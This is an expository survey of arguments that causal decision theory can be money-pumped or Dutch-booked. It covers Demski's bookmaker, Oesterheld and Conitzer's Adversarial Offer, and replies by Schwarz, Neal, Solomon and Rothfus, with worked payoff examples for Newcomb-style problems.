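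The argument works better against an agent that is unsure what it will do because it hasn't finished thinking. Nothing overrides this agent's choice, so it really does choose to sell, and it loses d. The agent needs only some positive credence in one-boxing, with no forced minimum. But it would not have bought B if it had realised that CDT would tell it to take both boxes.

### Self-knowledge and side effects

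An agent that knows what it will do is much harder to exploit. It gives every other action probability zero, so the argument requires its two expectations to match only for the action it takes. A committed two-boxer already meets this requirement, since two-boxing is worth $1,000 under both theories if the agent is certain to do it. Demski points out that this defence creates a problem in Death in Damascus. A man who is certain that he will stay is also certain that Death will be there, so under CDT he should flee. The usual CDT account therefore requires him to be uncertain, which leaves him open to exploitation by the bookmaker again.

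Demski rejects the objection that the agent reasonably changes its mind because, between the two trades, it learns what it is doing. Demski argues that the agent makes no new observation, and that if it will want to sell no matter what it learns, it should not have bought. The bookmaker doesn't need inside information either, because the agent itself knows the two expectations and the probability of the action.

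The argument also assumes that buying B doesn't change the probabilities of the actions. B gives a CDT agent no extra reason to take one box, because its causal value is zero, but other bets can change the decision. The commenter Diffractor raised the cosmic-ray problem in which the right path is worth −10. A bet large enough to make the right path attractive would lead the agent to take that path on purpose, which would eliminate the gap between the expectations.

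Demski responded with much smaller bets, in which the chance of a ray is one in a million and the chance of exploring is one in a billion. The bookmaker charges a millionth of a unit of utility for a contract that pays 2 if the agent goes right and a ray has struck it, then buys the contract back for a tenth of that price. The agent goes left, having lost nine-tenths of a millionth of a unit. However, the contract pays only if a ray has forced the agent to the right, and in that case the agent may be unable to choose whether to sell, so Mennen's objection applies here too.

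### Paying for boxes that are probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a loss that doesn't depend on a rare action. In its Adversarial Offer, a buyer can pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box he buys therefore contains money only 25% of the time. Under EDT, buying a box has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying neither.

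The seller left at most one of the boxes empty, so before choosing, the buyer must think that at least one has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. CDT recommends buying that box because its expected gain, calculated from those odds, is $0.50 or more, but the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers. An EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from the choice CDT makes on Tuesday.

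Neither scenario requires every action to have a minimum probability. The buyer loses money on the action that CDT recommends, so the loss doesn't shrink with epsilon as it does in Demski's argument. The loss depends on whether the seller can foresee a random draw. If she can't, a CDT buyer can toss a coin to choose a box and gain 50 cents on average. An EDT buyer who knew he was tossing the coin would value the boxes the same way.

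Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and that adding a cent to one box may break the tie. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw the buyer randomising, so a CDT buyer would avoid the coin and buy a box as before. But a buyer under forced exploration can't avoid randomising. If exploration counted as randomising, he would always find both boxes empty, so both theories would recommend buying as rarely as the rules allowed, and the disagreement this variant is meant to produce would disappear.

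The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer thinks one of them is worth at least $1.01, but the one he buys contains about 99 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

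A reply to *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* replaces the predictor with a crowd of CDT agents. Each agent chooses between two labels, one of which earns $1. Agents in the majority then lose $2, and those in the minority gain $2. Agents that reason alike all end up in the majority, so each loses at least $1. EDT agents would also lose $1 each if they had to play, so the game counts against CDT only if the agents may decline.

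### Whether EDT's inconsistencies are as bad

EDT agents also make plans that they later want to abandon. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit to one-boxing, but would take both boxes once it saw what was in them. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* notes that under every popular decision theory, the best plan can sometimes differ from the best choice at each step.

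Demski defends EDT for problems in which payoffs depend on the actions the agent takes, not on what it would have done in other situations. In these problems, a later choice contributes to the agent's earlier expectation exactly the evidential value it has when the agent makes it, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. An EDT agent therefore never wants in advance to change what it will later do. The standard Newcomb's problem is in this class, but the transparent version and XOR blackmail are not. A CDT agent facing the standard problem would want to commit in advance to one-boxing.

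CDT is arguably consistent in its own way. If the agent imagines an intervention that makes its later self take one box, it sees no benefit, because the intervention wouldn't change the prediction. Demski finds this defense less convincing, since the same agent would still pay to commit itself.

Oesterheld and Conitzer draw a different distinction, between their own scenario and problems in which the agent changes its mind. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent changes its mind once the predictor has examined it, because it can no longer influence the prediction. In the transparent version, an EDT agent changes its mind when it sees the contents, because its choice is no longer evidence about them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scenario, the agent has no such change of mind between Monday and Tuesday. This is a good reason to treat CDT's behaviour there as a separate problem, but Dutch books are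 not unique to CDT. In 2015 Conitzer published one against evidential decision theorists, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes without remembering whether she has woken before.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT tells anyone to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the buyer's beliefs before deliberation, but Schwarz thinks CDT recommends an option only if it looks best at the time of choice. A buyer about to take one box expects it to be empty, and a buyer about to decline expects both to be full, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay on Monday.

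If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but could understand the view that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option. CDT then no longer recommends a loss, but it may not recommend any option to a predictable buyer.

Stable options can lose money too. In Psycho Insurance, a case from Ahmed, pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected it and earns $1 otherwise. The agent may then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent who presses and bets loses $0.50 whether or not the prediction was right. Schwarz finds that an agent who expects to press may have no reason to change course, but that not pressing is also stable and yields $0.50. A version of CDT that requires the best stable option avoids the sure loss, while one that permits any stable option may not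 avoid it, although Schwarz doubts that pressing is stable.

Schwarz finds a case from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next, and a debt of $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent holds A. If it expects to keep A, it thinks B contains $100, so swapping would gain it $40. If it expects to swap, it thinks A contains the debt and B is empty, so swapping would still leave it $40 better off than keeping A. CDT therefore always recommends swapping, and with an infallible predictor the agent always loses $60, while an EDT agent breaks even. Schwarz replies that, as in Newcomb's problem, the predictor gives CDT agents worse boxes.

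Other replies question whether such problems can arise. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) examines Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction was right. An agent that applies CDT one stage at a time can take one box and bet that the predictor was right, for a total of $125 or −$75. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would have yielded $50 more in either case. Neal argues that the problem could arise only if the predictor simulated the agent's thoughts, and that CDT would then give a sensible answer once the agent had resolved some initial instability. Oesterheld and Conitzer's scenario is harder to dismiss in this way because it uses a predictable program.

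Solomon appeals to risk aversion in a similar case by the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If the predictor expects the agent to take a box, she puts all $100 in the other box. If she expects it to take the envelope, she puts $50 in each box. Ordinary CDT always prefers one of the boxes to the envelope, because their expected values add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. Solomon's example of a risk-averse agent values a box by squaring the probability of getting at least $50 and the probability of getting $100, then multiplying each square by $50 and adding the results. If it gives the envelope prediction a probability of 50% and each box prediction 25%, it values each box at $31.25 and takes the envelope.

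The same rule helps less with the Adversarial Offer. Under this rule, a box that is full with probability p is worth −1 + 3p², so the buyer declines when p is 50% but buys when p is above about 58%. A buyer who expects to decline thinks both boxes are probably full, and so wants to buy one after all.

Spencer also built a two-stage version, in which a CDT agent takes a guaranteed $35 to avoid a room where it could have had the $40 envelope. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces this choice to a difference in how CDT values present and future acts, which Demski's bookmaker also exploits, and proposes a version of CDT that values both in the same way.

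Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a CDT agent that follows the best plan it could have chosen in advance. This agent would refuse to pay on Monday but would still buy a box in the single-choice version. They see more promise in an agent that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of these distributions, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so earns $1,000 more under every distribution.
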